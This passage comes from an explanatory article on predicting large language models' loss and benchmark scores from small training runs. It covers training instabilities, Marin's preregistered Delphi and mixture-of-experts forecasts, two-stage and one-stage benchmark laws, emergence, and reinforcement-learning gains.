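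The recipe also needs a rule for how long to train. Many ladders train every model on the same number of tokens per parameter, commonly about 20. Using a constant ratio follows from Hoffmann's finding that parameters and tokens should grow together.

### Failures that small runs hide

If the learning rate gets further from its best value as models grow, the fitted curve can have the wrong slope even though nothing visibly goes wrong. Poor settings had this effect in Kaplan's study.

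A more dramatic problem is that training can become unstable when a recipe is scaled up. Marin's retrospective on its 32-billion-parameter model describes the run as largely a scaled-up version of the recipe for an 8-billion-parameter model, with mostly the same data mix and learning-rate schedule. But the loss became unstable between about 70,000 and 80,000 steps, and the team had to make a change partway through the run to fix it.

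Before launching its 535-billion-parameter model in August 2026, Marin spent a month looking for problems of this sort, and Dial describes several. One was a faulty calculation, split across several chips, that made the size of the model's last layer collapse in about one run in ten, or roughly once every 10,000 steps. A short test would usually miss this, but the planned run, at 18 trillion tokens in batches of 46.1 million, would take about 390,000 steps.

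Dial's team also found that its small training run had been stable by only a narrow margin. The largest spike in one layer's gradient (the signal the optimiser uses to change the weights) was about six times the typical value, which looked harmless. But when the team raised that layer's learning rate by 20%, the largest spike was about 60 times the typical value, and with a 40% rise it was about 700 times. A slight error in the rule for larger models could have used up that margin, so the team changed how the optimiser treated that layer.

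The remaining fault appeared only in models trained on far more text than the usual ratio of tokens to parameters calls for, so a ladder with a constant, moderate ratio would not have exposed it. The scores that the model converts into probabilities kept growing until the loss diverged. A small penalty on large scores, called z-loss, prevents this, and Marin had already used it against the same symptom in its 8-billion-parameter model.

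These cases suggest testing small models under harsher conditions than the plan requires, for example with learning rates that are too high or runs that are too long. Researchers can also compare whole training curves instead of final losses. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, trained families of models in which width, depth, learning rate, batch size and weight decay changed together by rule. After a simple rescaling, the loss curves of the different sizes overlapped. If a large run follows the same recipe, its rescaled curve should match too, so an early departure would be a reason to look for a fault before most of the money is spent.

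Even a stable ladder of training runs leaves untested the choices that researchers held fixed. In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues released more than 4,000 checkpoints from models of up to 2 billion parameters in many different shapes. Some runs also varied the learning rate and its final decay. They found that these choices affect the recommendations derived from the fitted scaling law. A forecast for a fixed recipe can still hold, because the large run will use the same fixed choices, but a general claim about the best model size for a given budget is less well supported.

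### The same data, or the same ratio

Everyone who builds a ladder has to decide how much data to train each model on. One option is to use the same number of tokens for every model. Another is to keep the ratio of tokens to parameters constant, so that a model ten times larger is trained on ten times as many tokens. The table shows both options, with losses calculated from the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to Hoffmann's runs.

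| Parameters | Loss with 100 billion tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss with 20 tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.81 | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 3.44 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1 billion | 2.37 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.53 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 10 billion | 2.17 | 6 × 10²¹ | 2.13 | 1.2 × 10²² |
| 100 billion | 2.09 | 6 × 10²² | 1.96 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

The losses level off at 2.01 when the data is held constant, because the part of the loss that comes from limited data never shrinks. They approach 1.82 when the ratio is held constant instead. A forecaster who fitted a curve to the first column of losses and used it to predict a large run with more text would overestimate the loss, and might conclude that scaling had nearly stopped working.

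When every model trains on the same amount of data, a tenfold increase in size takes ten times the compute, rather than the hundred times it takes when data grows in proportion to size. Any difference between two models then comes from their size and the settings that go with it. Constant data also suits a company that has run out of good text, the case that Vegesna and colleagues studied. But because every run has the same length, the ladder can't test the rule for adjusting the learning rate to longer runs.

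A constant ratio of tokens to parameters suits a company that intends to keep that ratio in the large run. Many companies instead train a smaller model for longer than is optimal, because a smaller model costs less to use. A ladder at 20 tokens per parameter provides no evidence about a model trained at 500. It is safer to vary model size and the number of tokens separately. Hoffmann's fixed-compute profiles do this, and *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) also describes training each of several model sizes on different numbers of tokens. Both methods require more runs than a ladder with a constant ratio.

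### The Delphi forecast

Marin's Delphi suite, released in May 2026, is the best open test of whether a fixed recipe can support a long extrapolation. David Hall and Percy Liang began Marin at Stanford in 2024, and its full-time engineers now work for a non-profit, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

The project first had to stop changing its recipes in the middle of training. The team had trained its 8- and 32-billion-parameter models that way, monitoring each run closely and making changes when the evidence suggested an improvement. This can produce a good model, but nobody can forecast the result from a ladder, because the recipe isn't final until the run ends. Delphi replaced this approach with a formula that turns a compute budget into a complete configuration.

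The new recipe also has fewer settings to adjust. Marin used an optimiser called AdamH, which keeps each of the main weight matrices at the overall size it had at the start. This makes weight decay unnecessary, so the recipe needs no rule for setting it. A Complete(d)P-style rule sets the learning rate and corrects for longer runs by multiplying the rate by (2.5 billion/T)^0.3, where T is again the number of training tokens. For a run of 600 billion tokens, the correction alone cuts the learning rate to about a fifth of its reference value. The exponent of 0.3 is close to the 0.346 that Marin later fitted for a different kind of model.

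Delphi's compute budgets run from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. At the smaller budgets, Marin trained models of several sizes, including some with a deliberately poor ratio of tokens to parameters. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* describes a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on only 7 billion tokens, about one token per parameter. Such a model wastes compute, but it helps to locate the best size for its budget. At 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, Marin trained models only at the predicted best size, some with more than one random seed, and left these models out of the fit.

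The largest model has 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. Marin preregistered its forecast, putting it on record before the result could be known, and the final loss came within 0.2% of it. The largest run in the fitted ladder used 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The forecast extrapolated to roughly 300 times that compute, a wider span than the hundredfold range the ladder covered.

Marin reported this result itself, but outsiders can check much more of it than of OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, because Marin published the code for the recipe, the model checkpoints, the data behind its charts and links to the training logs. Marin's error of 0.2% is also far below the 4% that Choshen and colleagues found typical for other people's models.

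Researchers have since used Delphi for other forecasts, including some of benchmark scores. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* applies the same approach to midtraining, a later stage in which a model trains on selected material, here mathematics. It fits a curve to the loss on mathematical text at budgets up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and compares the predictions with results at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP. Readers can drop the largest runs from the fit. The predictions are already worse when the largest remaining run is 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the fit fails when it is much smaller.

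### A forecast for a mixture-of-experts model

Delphi's models are dense, but most leading models now use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. Such a model can have many parameters without using them all for every token. This is a different recipe, with extra choices such as the number of experts and how the model spreads tokens among them. Delphi's curve could not predict the loss of these models, so Marin had to build a new ladder.

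In spring 2026 the project launched a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for any one token. It was trained on a trillion tokens, using about 10²³ FLOP. Liang (2026) gave the preregistered loss as 2.252 in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, and the site that reposted the announcement said the run beat the forecast. Hall (2026) wrote in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the result was within 1% of the prediction. Together, the two accounts imply a final loss between about 2.23 and 2.252.

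A second mixture-of-experts model, Snowball, has 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Dial reports that it too finished within 1% of its loss target, and that neither run had a loss spike. The two runs used similar amounts of compute, but the first model was trained on about 63 tokens per active parameter and Snowball on about 5,000, so the forecasts held at very different ratios.

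A forecast error of one per cent is much larger than Delphi's, and more than a third of the improvement that ten times the compute would bring at Chinchilla's scale. The forecast is accurate enough to show that the run worked as intended, but not to choose between two recipes whose results differ by half a per cent.

### When a run beats its forecast

A loss below the forecast is as much a forecasting error as a loss above it, even though it means a better model. The prediction was 2.252, so results of 2.23 and 2.274 would both miss by 0.022. If the loss was low because the small models in the ladder were slightly mistuned, the curve fitted to them was wrong, and the next forecast from it could miss by more.

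Treating a loss lower than predicted as a success also rewards teams for padding their forecasts. A team that adds a little to every predicted loss will beat most of its predictions and look both skilful and prudent. The only protection is to score the size of the miss in either direction and to ask for an error range in advance.

Forecasting is harder when the team changes the recipe during the run. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model, with 23 billion parameters active, trained on 18 trillion tokens, using about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Open Athena published a forecast of its score on Paloma, a standard collection of test texts, based on runs 300 times smaller. It called the forecast a lower bound on performance because the team would keep improving the model during training. In early September, Hall reported that the run was matching the predictions. The run finished on 5 November. By then the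 team had updated the data mix, moved to a planned second phase of data and twice increased the length of text the model could handle at once.

A lower bound of this kind is a sensible promise to a donor, since it is the least they can expect, but it is a weak test of the scaling law. The final result could beat the bound because the curve was accurate and the changes to the recipe helped, or because the curve predicted too high a loss and the changes did nothing. To tell these apart, the team would have to compare the curve with the loss just before the first change, or estimate the effect of each change in separate small runs.

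### A thousand times larger

Delphi and the 129-billion-parameter model show that a careful team without a leading company's resources can write down a recipe and predict its loss almost correctly at hundreds of times the compute of the ladder's largest run. But neither recipe had to work at 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a thousand times the compute of Delphi's largest run.

Distance alone is a fairly small obstacle. The top of Delphi's ladder is about 2.5 powers of ten below 10²³ FLOP and about 5.5 below 10²⁶. If the fit's only fault were a slightly wrong slope, the relative error in the reducible loss would be a little more than twice as large at 10²⁶ as at 10²³. A wrong estimate of the irreducible loss could do more harm. The worse danger is that the recipe stops working, because it leaves too little margin against an instability or because its learning-rate rule drifts away from the best value.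 No statistical treatment of the small runs' losses can reveal that.

Error ranges can understate the uncertainty of a forecast. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, tested standard confidence intervals on simulated scaling data and found them too narrow beyond the fitted range of compute, so the true loss falls outside them more often than it should. The usual calculation assumes that the formula is correct and that the errors follow a bell curve, and both assumptions may fail in extrapolation.

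Two successes are also a small sample. A method that failed one time in three would still succeed twice in a row 44% of the time. Marin's tests aren't independent either, because the same team ran them with much of the same software. A company planning a run of 10²⁶ FLOP could keep the extrapolation to 300-fold by building a ladder that reaches about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, three times the compute of Delphi's largest model. A leading company can afford that, but it would be testing its own recipe, with its own data and optimiser, and Marin's results are no evidence that those will scale as smoothly.

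## From predicted loss to predicted benchmark scores

A company that can forecast the loss of a large run still does not know what the model will be able to do. Loss is an average over every token in the test text, and very few of those tokens test any particular skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. If a model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 1, the probability it gives to the right answer rises from 0.7% to 37%, but the average loss falls by only 0.0004. The 0.2% error that Marin achieved with Delphi would be 0.004 at a loss of 2, ten times as large as that fall.

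Loss and ability are still closely connected as long as the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, settings, architecture or tokenizer. But forecasters must still extrapolate, because the large model will reach a lower loss than any earlier model has, and the small models show only which scores go with higher losses.

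A curve that predicts benchmark scores from loss applies only to one mix of training data and one text used to measure loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. At a given loss, the RedPajama models scored higher when loss was measured on C4 text, but the C4 models scored higher when it was measured on computer code.

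### Emergence

Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models score near zero or no better than guessing on tests of it, while larger ones have it. Jason Wei and others documented many cases in 2022. If abilities really appear this way, researchers cannot forecast them from a ladder of small models.

Rylan Schaeffer and other researchers replied in 2023 that the jump often comes from the scoring. Many benchmarks give credit only for a completely correct answer, and they contain too few questions to measure a very low success rate. In an invented example, a model must get all ten steps of a task right. The steps are independent, and each tenfold increase in compute adds ten percentage points to the accuracy on a single step.

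| Compute | Accuracy on one step | Success on all ten steps | −ln(success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 6.93 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.6% | 5.11 |
| 100 | 70% | 2.8% | 3.57 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 10.7% | 2.23 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 34.9% | 1.05 |

On a test with 100 such tasks, the two smallest models would most likely solve none. The last tenfold increase adds 24 points, more than twice as much as all the earlier ones together. A researcher who gave credit for each step would instead have seen a straight line, because accuracy on single steps rose steadily. A researcher with only the whole-task results could have seen a roughly straight line by plotting the right-hand column, but measuring the smallest model's 0.1% success rate would have taken thousands of attempts.

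The arithmetic is not in dispute, but critics doubt how much it explains. Performance on some tasks still jumps abruptly under finer scoring, and Lourie, Hu and Cho cite research that describes these tasks as "stubbornly emergent". Du and others argued in 2024 that some abilities begin to improve only once the pretraining loss has fallen below a threshold. If so, results from a model whose loss is still above the threshold give no information about the ability, however finely they are scored. A practical objection is that a user who needs all ten steps of a task gets nothing from a model that completes seven, so usefulness can jump even if skill improves gradually.

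For forecasting, the main question in this dispute is whether small models show any measurable signal that keeps rising with scale. They do in the ten-step task. Such a signal is easy to find when the steps are known in advance, and much harder to find for a skill that nobody has yet broken into parts.

### GPT-4's programming score

OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 used much the same quantity as the right-hand column of the table. HumanEval is a set of problems that ask for a short Python function, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI fitted

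−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = αC^(−k),

where C is the training compute, α and k are positive constants, and E_P is the average over a set of problems P. As compute grows, the average logarithm of the pass rate rises towards zero, which corresponds to solving every problem every time.

The formula works only where small models sometimes succeed, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore restricted the fit to problems that every model used in the fit solved at least once, given many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six buckets by how well the smaller models did on them. Those models were trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The report charts only the third-easiest bucket, where the forecast was close. OpenAI says the forecasts for the other buckets were almost as accurate, except for the easiest, on which GPT-4 did worse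 than predicted. The report doesn't include the size of any error.

The forecast also differs from the score that people quote, which is the average pass rate rather than the average of its logarithm. Two problems with pass rates of 90% and 10% have the same average pass rate as two problems at 50% each, but the average logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 30% for the first pair and 50% for the second. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval, against 48.1% for GPT-3.5, but OpenAI did not publish a forecast of that score. Leaving out the hardest problems matters because a new ability would appear there. OpenAI assumed that the same law held for those problems and had no way to check.

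The best feature of this forecast is that OpenAI registered it before training finished, using only information from before the run began. Outsiders cannot check the record, as with the loss forecast, but the procedure is stricter than that of most published studies.

OpenAI also described a task, called hindsight neglect, on which extrapolation would have failed. It comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given its odds, ignoring whether the bet won. Accuracy had fallen as OpenAI's earlier models grew, so extending the trend would have meant predicting a further fall for GPT-4, but accuracy rose instead.

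### Two stages

Meta forecast a Llama 3 benchmark score in two stages, first from compute to the loss on the benchmark's correct answers, then from that loss to accuracy. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI extended the method to eight benchmarks and published the errors for each. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, define the task loss as the model's loss on the text of the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. They assume that it follows Hoffmann's formula for model size and data, with separate constants for each benchmark. An S-shaped curve then turns this task loss, L, into accuracy:

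Acc(L) = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b.

Forecasters choose the constants a, b, k and L₀ so that accuracy starts near chance when loss is high, climbs steeply around L₀, and flattens when loss is low.

The ladder had 16 models, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on between 20 and 200 tokens per parameter. The targets were two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters and about 4 trillion tokens, the other with 13 billion and 5 trillion. The whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute of the two targets, and the larger target used about 200 times as much as the ladder's largest run. For the second stage the researchers used some 1,400 checkpoints from partway through the small runs, plus one invented point at which zero loss gives perfect accuracy. The results for the 13-billion-parameter model were:

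| Benchmark | Forecast | Actual | Miss (points) | Error in task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.3 | 51.6 | 0.3 | 0.2% |
| PIQA | 82.1 | 83.0 | 0.9 | 2.7% |
| Social IQa | 59.9 | 61.6 | 1.7 | 3.6% |
| HellaSwag | 85.3 | 83.2 | 2.1 | 1.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6 | 74.1 | 3.5 | 18.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 44.9 | 48.6 | 3.7 | 0.9% |
| ARC-Easy | 77.2 | 87.2 | 10.0 | 16.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.7 | 63.8 | 11.1 | 9.4% |

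Across both targets, the forecasts came within about 2 points on the first four benchmarks and missed by an average of 6.9 points on the others. The right-hand column shows that errors in the predicted loss were only loosely related to errors in the predicted score. The score forecast was off by 3.7 points for OpenBookQA, where the loss forecast was almost exact, and by about the same amount for CommonsenseQA, where the loss forecast was very poor. On the two ARC benchmarks, which consist of school science questions, both stages erred in the same direction, so their errors added up.

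The MMLU figures also depend on the answer format. Bhagia and colleagues counted the option with the lowest loss as the model's answer. In the more familiar format, the model sees all the options and answers with a letter, which models cannot do reliably until they have several billion parameters. The ladder's small models would have given almost no signal in that format.

To spot unreliable forecasts before the large run, the researchers propose measuring how much the task loss fluctuates over the last ten checkpoints of the largest small model. Across ten benchmarks, this noise correlated strongly with the second-stage error for the smaller target (r = 0.82). Most of the correlation comes from one benchmark, WinoGrande, where the noise and the error were both very large. Without WinoGrande, the published figures give a correlation of only about 0.33, so the noise can flag an extreme case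 but is little help in ranking the other benchmarks by error. The researchers had already dropped WinoGrande and BoolQ from the main forecast because scores on them did not rise steadily along the ladder.

### One stage

Every extra stage is another chance to be wrong. Researchers at Apple therefore went back to a single formula. In Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, the law for models with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters is

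−log Q = A/C^α,

where Q is the accuracy. It has the same form as OpenAI's law for HumanEval, but it applies to the ordinary benchmark score. For multiple-choice tests, Q is the accuracy after a correction for guessing, (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance), so a model that only guesses gets zero.

A formula with only two constants can produce an S-shaped curve. If α is 0.2, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −log Q by 0.63. A score of 1.8% then rises to 8%, 20%, 36%, 53% and 67% over the next five tenfold increases, slowly at first, then faster, then more slowly again.

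Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of runs that used up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error of 2.0 points. The error was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. A version with separate terms for model size and data also predicted scores for runs with different ratios of tokens to parameters, with an average error of 1.8 points on runs left out of the fit.

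When Apple's researchers compared the methods on their own models, the one-stage law had an average error of 1.5 points, and two versions of the two-stage method had errors of 4.4 and 4.7. But when Bhagia and colleagues had earlier merged their two formulas into one, the forecasts for the 7-billion-parameter target got worse on four of the eight benchmarks. The number of constants may explain the disagreement. The merged formula had seven, fitted to 16 models, whereas Apple's law has two, fitted to dozens of compute budgets. Apple's researchers also extrapolated over a much smaller increase in compute, so their study does not show that one stage would beat two at 200 times the compute.

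Apple's law still needs small models that have begun to succeed, because the researchers fitted it only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. Lower scores were too noisy. The law also assumes that a large enough model would answer everything correctly, which is impossible if the benchmark's answer key contains errors. An appendix adds a lower ceiling to account for this. The curve also depends on the training data. Models trained only on C4 improved predictably at general questions but stayed at chance on code and maths.

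### Why multiple choice is difficult

On a multiple-choice test, a model can become more confident in the correct answer and still get the question wrong. Suppose it gives the correct answer a probability of 40%. It gets the question right if the other three options have 20% each, but wrong if one of them has the remaining 60%. A forecast of 40% for the correct answer is therefore not enough to predict whether the model will get the question right.

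*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced this problem through each step of the scoring, using five model families and a dozen benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. The next scoring step, which rescales the probabilities of the listed options so that they add up to one, reduced that share to 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

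Larger models tend to give more probability to plausible wrong answers as well as to right ones, and the balance between them differs from question to question. The effects on the score do not cancel out when averaged over many questions, because a shift of probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them was nearly as probable as the correct answer.

The Brier score gives partial credit, because it measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that it did little to restore the link between scores and compute. This weakens the hope that a smoother score will eliminate emergence. They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option for each question. That may be too difficult, because the probability on the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude for a given probability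 on the correct answer. Bhagia and colleagues tried a simpler version, a task loss that takes the wrong options into account. It improved predictions on CommonsenseQA and Social IQa, but raised the relative error on MMLU from about 1% to nearly 20%.

### Tasks that follow no stable law

All these methods assume that scores follow a regular curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho checked this on 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough to fit a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear trend, or showed no trend.

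Some of the tasks outside the 39% may still be predictable by other methods. The researchers tested for only one kind of curve and classed a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular, although an S-shaped law might have fit it. Many of the models were also tiny by current standards, and if every model is guessing on a task, the scores will show no trend even if larger models later do better.

Their comparison of two research projects is harder to dismiss. Three of the ten tasks that appeared in both projects showed different trends. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in the other, which gave the model more answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, looked trendless in one project only because that project's models covered too narrow a range of losses. A company therefore has to measure a benchmark's curve again with its own prompts, data and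 scoring, rather than apply a published law to its own models.

### Learning from other models

Public models offer a way round the shortage of large runs, since other companies have already paid for them. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. Three underlying quantities accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first of these, a sort of general ability, for nearly 80% by itself. If S is the list of these quantities for a model, its accuracy on some other task is

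accuracy = h × σ(β·S + α), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

where h sets the ceiling, and β and α are fitted. Within a family f, S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute: S = θ_f log C + ν_f. Families differ in how much ability they get from a given amount of compute, but the step from ability to task score is the same for all.

The method produced some of the best evidence that emergence can be gradual. Ruan and colleagues took four tasks that Wei and others had labelled emergent and fitted the law to weaker models only. With dozens of models instead of the usual handful, the supposed jumps became smooth curves. The law's predictions for stronger models were typically off by 6 to 11 points, compared with 11 to 35 for a fit to training compute alone. For the two arithmetic tasks, the researchers lowered the cut-off between weaker and stronger models because too many models below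 the original cut-off were already near perfect. The lower cut-off made the test harder, but they chose it after seeing the scores.

They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. They report that the formulas held up. This was a proper preregistration, but a limited one, because the forecast for Llama 3.1 used that model's own scores on the standard benchmarks and so could only be made after the model was trained. The researchers say that the method does not apply directly to pretraining decisions. A company could forecast S from its own ladder, but that would again be a two-stage method, with the errors of both stages.

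Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* that fitting separate constants for every family and benchmark fits the data poorly and predicts weakly. In their model, each family has a hidden level of ability, and model size and training data add to it by the same rule in every family. Because they treat the hidden level as a random quantity, they can calculate a range of scores for an untested model as well as a single best guess.

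Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to predict benchmark scores instead of using a formula. They trained it on the records of 144 public training runs. It takes the benchmark scores from the first 20% of a new run and the model's probabilities on 256,000 individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve fitted to loss, even though Hu and colleagues gave the curve the true future loss, which no real forecaster would have. About nine tenths of the improvement came from using the earlier scores, and the rest from the token probabilities.

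The network also produces error ranges, and 77.6% of the results fell inside ranges meant to contain 80%. It correctly predicted which of two runs would end up better on a task 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the fitted curve. Its forecasts start when a fifth of the run is over, so they can help a company decide whether to stop a disappointing run but not whether to begin one. The network has also been tested only on multiple-choice tasks.

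### Giving small models hints

The remaining difficulty is a benchmark so hard that every model in the ladder scores near zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) makes such a benchmark easier by degrees, until even small models have some success. One method shows the model the first part of a worked solution, another shows the whole solution with some words hidden, and a third lets a stronger model that has seen the solution influence each word the small model writes. In each method, a number H sets the amount of help, and H = 0 is the original test.

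Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and help worked much like extra compute. The researchers therefore fitted both together:

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)),

where C is the logarithm of compute to base 10, A and B are the upper and lower limits of the curve, and F is a floor for models that have not got started. The ratio β₂/β₁ is an exchange rate, the number of tenfold increases in compute that one unit of help is worth. Small models with plenty of help determine the shape of the curve, and setting H to zero gives the forecast for a large model with none.

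The researchers tested this on Marin's Delphi ladder, where models score close to zero on GSM8K until about 10²² FLOP. The 10²³ FLOP model scores 25.9%. The hinted law, fitted only to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP, predicted that score to within 3 points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOP reduced its error only to 12 points. The hinted law reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3 across the Delphi ladder and several families of finished models, tested on GSM8K, a mathematics competition and a set of expert-level questions.

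Part of the gain over the older method comes from how badly that method does when it has almost no usable data. In one case, an ordinary curve fitted to two small Qwen models predicted a score of almost 100% for a larger one that scored 12%. A sensible forecaster would have declined to make that prediction. The main results also leave out families in which even the largest model scored zero, where a forecaster might raise a false alarm.

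Some kinds of hint also worked only in certain cases. The good Delphi forecast used a stronger model as a teacher, but the same technique gave poor forecasts for the finished families when the teacher came from within the family. On Delphi, the two methods that show the model part of a solution had large errors in opposite directions beyond a tenfold extrapolation, and did well only when the researchers averaged them. Random variation also mattered a great deal. The average error on Delphi was 10.2 points when most compute budgets had only one run, compared with 3.3 points when each budget had several.

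### How far ahead, and by which method

Averages over many tasks are easier to forecast than single tasks, because some of the errors cancel. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, fitted the average error rate on 17 tasks with

Err = ε − k × e^(−γL),

where L is the loss on general web text and ε, k and γ are constants. The forecast for a model with about 20 times the compute was within one point. They had picked the 17 from the same 46 tasks that Lourie, Hu and Cho later examined, keeping those on which at least one small model already beat chance by 10 points. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) describes a similar pattern in a test on past models from eleven architectures. The average error on combined benchmarks was 6 points over a tenfold increase in compute. More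 than half of the individual tasks also came out with errors below 10%, but a minority, often multiple-choice tasks, missed by far more.

The studies cover very different distances:

| Forecast | Increase in compute | Error | Method fixed before the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues, 12 benchmarks | up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points on average | no record of it |
| Epoch AI, combined benchmarks | 10 times | 6 points on average | no |
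| Gadre and colleagues, average of 17 tasks | about 20 times | under 1 point | no record of it |
| Bhagia and colleagues, 8 benchmarks | about 80 and 200 times | 0.3 to 11.1 points | no |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, GSM8K on Delphi | 1,000 times | under 3 points | no |
| OpenAI, part of HumanEval | at least 1,000 times | not published | yes, by its own account |

Forecasting scores at ten or twenty times the compute of the small models seems realistic for a broad average, or for a large benchmark on which the small models already do clearly better than chance. At a hundred times the compute, forecasts for single benchmarks can be off by ten points with no reliable warning. The successful forecasts at a thousand times the compute were for one maths test and part of one programming test. No method has a record of successfully forecasting an ability that no small model shows, even with help.

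The right-hand column matters because a researcher who already knows the answer can try several methods and report the one that worked. Bhagia and colleagues disclosed that they compared four versions of their method on the same two target models and kept the version with task loss because it did best on MMLU, the benchmark they cared about most. Using loss on general web text instead would have cut the relative error on ARC-Challenge for the 7-billion-parameter model from 16.9% to 1.4%. If they had picked the best of the four versions for each benchmark, every error for that model would have been below 3%.

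Their figures also allow a fairer test, in which a forecaster picks the version of the method that works best for each benchmark on the 7-billion-parameter model and only then predicts the larger model's scores. Seven of the eight forecasts would have been within 4% of the actual score, and the eighth, for OpenBookQA, would have missed by about 10%. This is a mild test, because the two models are closely related and the larger used only about two and a half times the compute. A company could repeat it across a larger gap in compute by training a medium-sized model, choosing its method on that model, and writing down the forecast before the large run begins.

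## Forecasting gains from reinforcement learning

A forecast of pretraining loss covers only the first stage of training, and few customers use the model as it is at that stage. Before release, the company trains the model further with reinforcement learning, which can make it much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 show how large the effect can be. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) relays Kaplan's figures, which put both models' pretraining loss between 0.902 and 0.904. On Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, however, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. Models without reasoning training, at their pace of progress, would take more than three and a half years to gain those 22 points. Epoch AI's public index puts o3 at 147, so the exact gap depends on the version used. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and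 3.7 Sonnet follow the same pattern, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss.

A model with a lower loss can also have a lower score. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, at about 0.876, but also a lower score, at 137. Ranking the two by loss would have wrongly put GPT-4.5 first, even if the forecaster knew both losses exactly. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets it access that knowledge. On this account, forecasting a model's loss means forecasting the knowledge that reinforcement learning can draw on.

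Reinforcement learning may not account for all 22 points. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that companies began using more reinforcement learning, more compute per answer and long written reasoning within the same few months.

### Training compute, attempts and thinking time

The compute for reinforcement learning covers both generating several attempts at each problem and adjusting the parameters. In the standard set-up in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), 64 of 80 chips generated attempts and the other 16 adjusted the parameters. The 6ND rule doesn't fit this process, so researchers often count GPU-hours instead. GPU-hours depend on the software as well as the amount of arithmetic, because idle chips still add hours.

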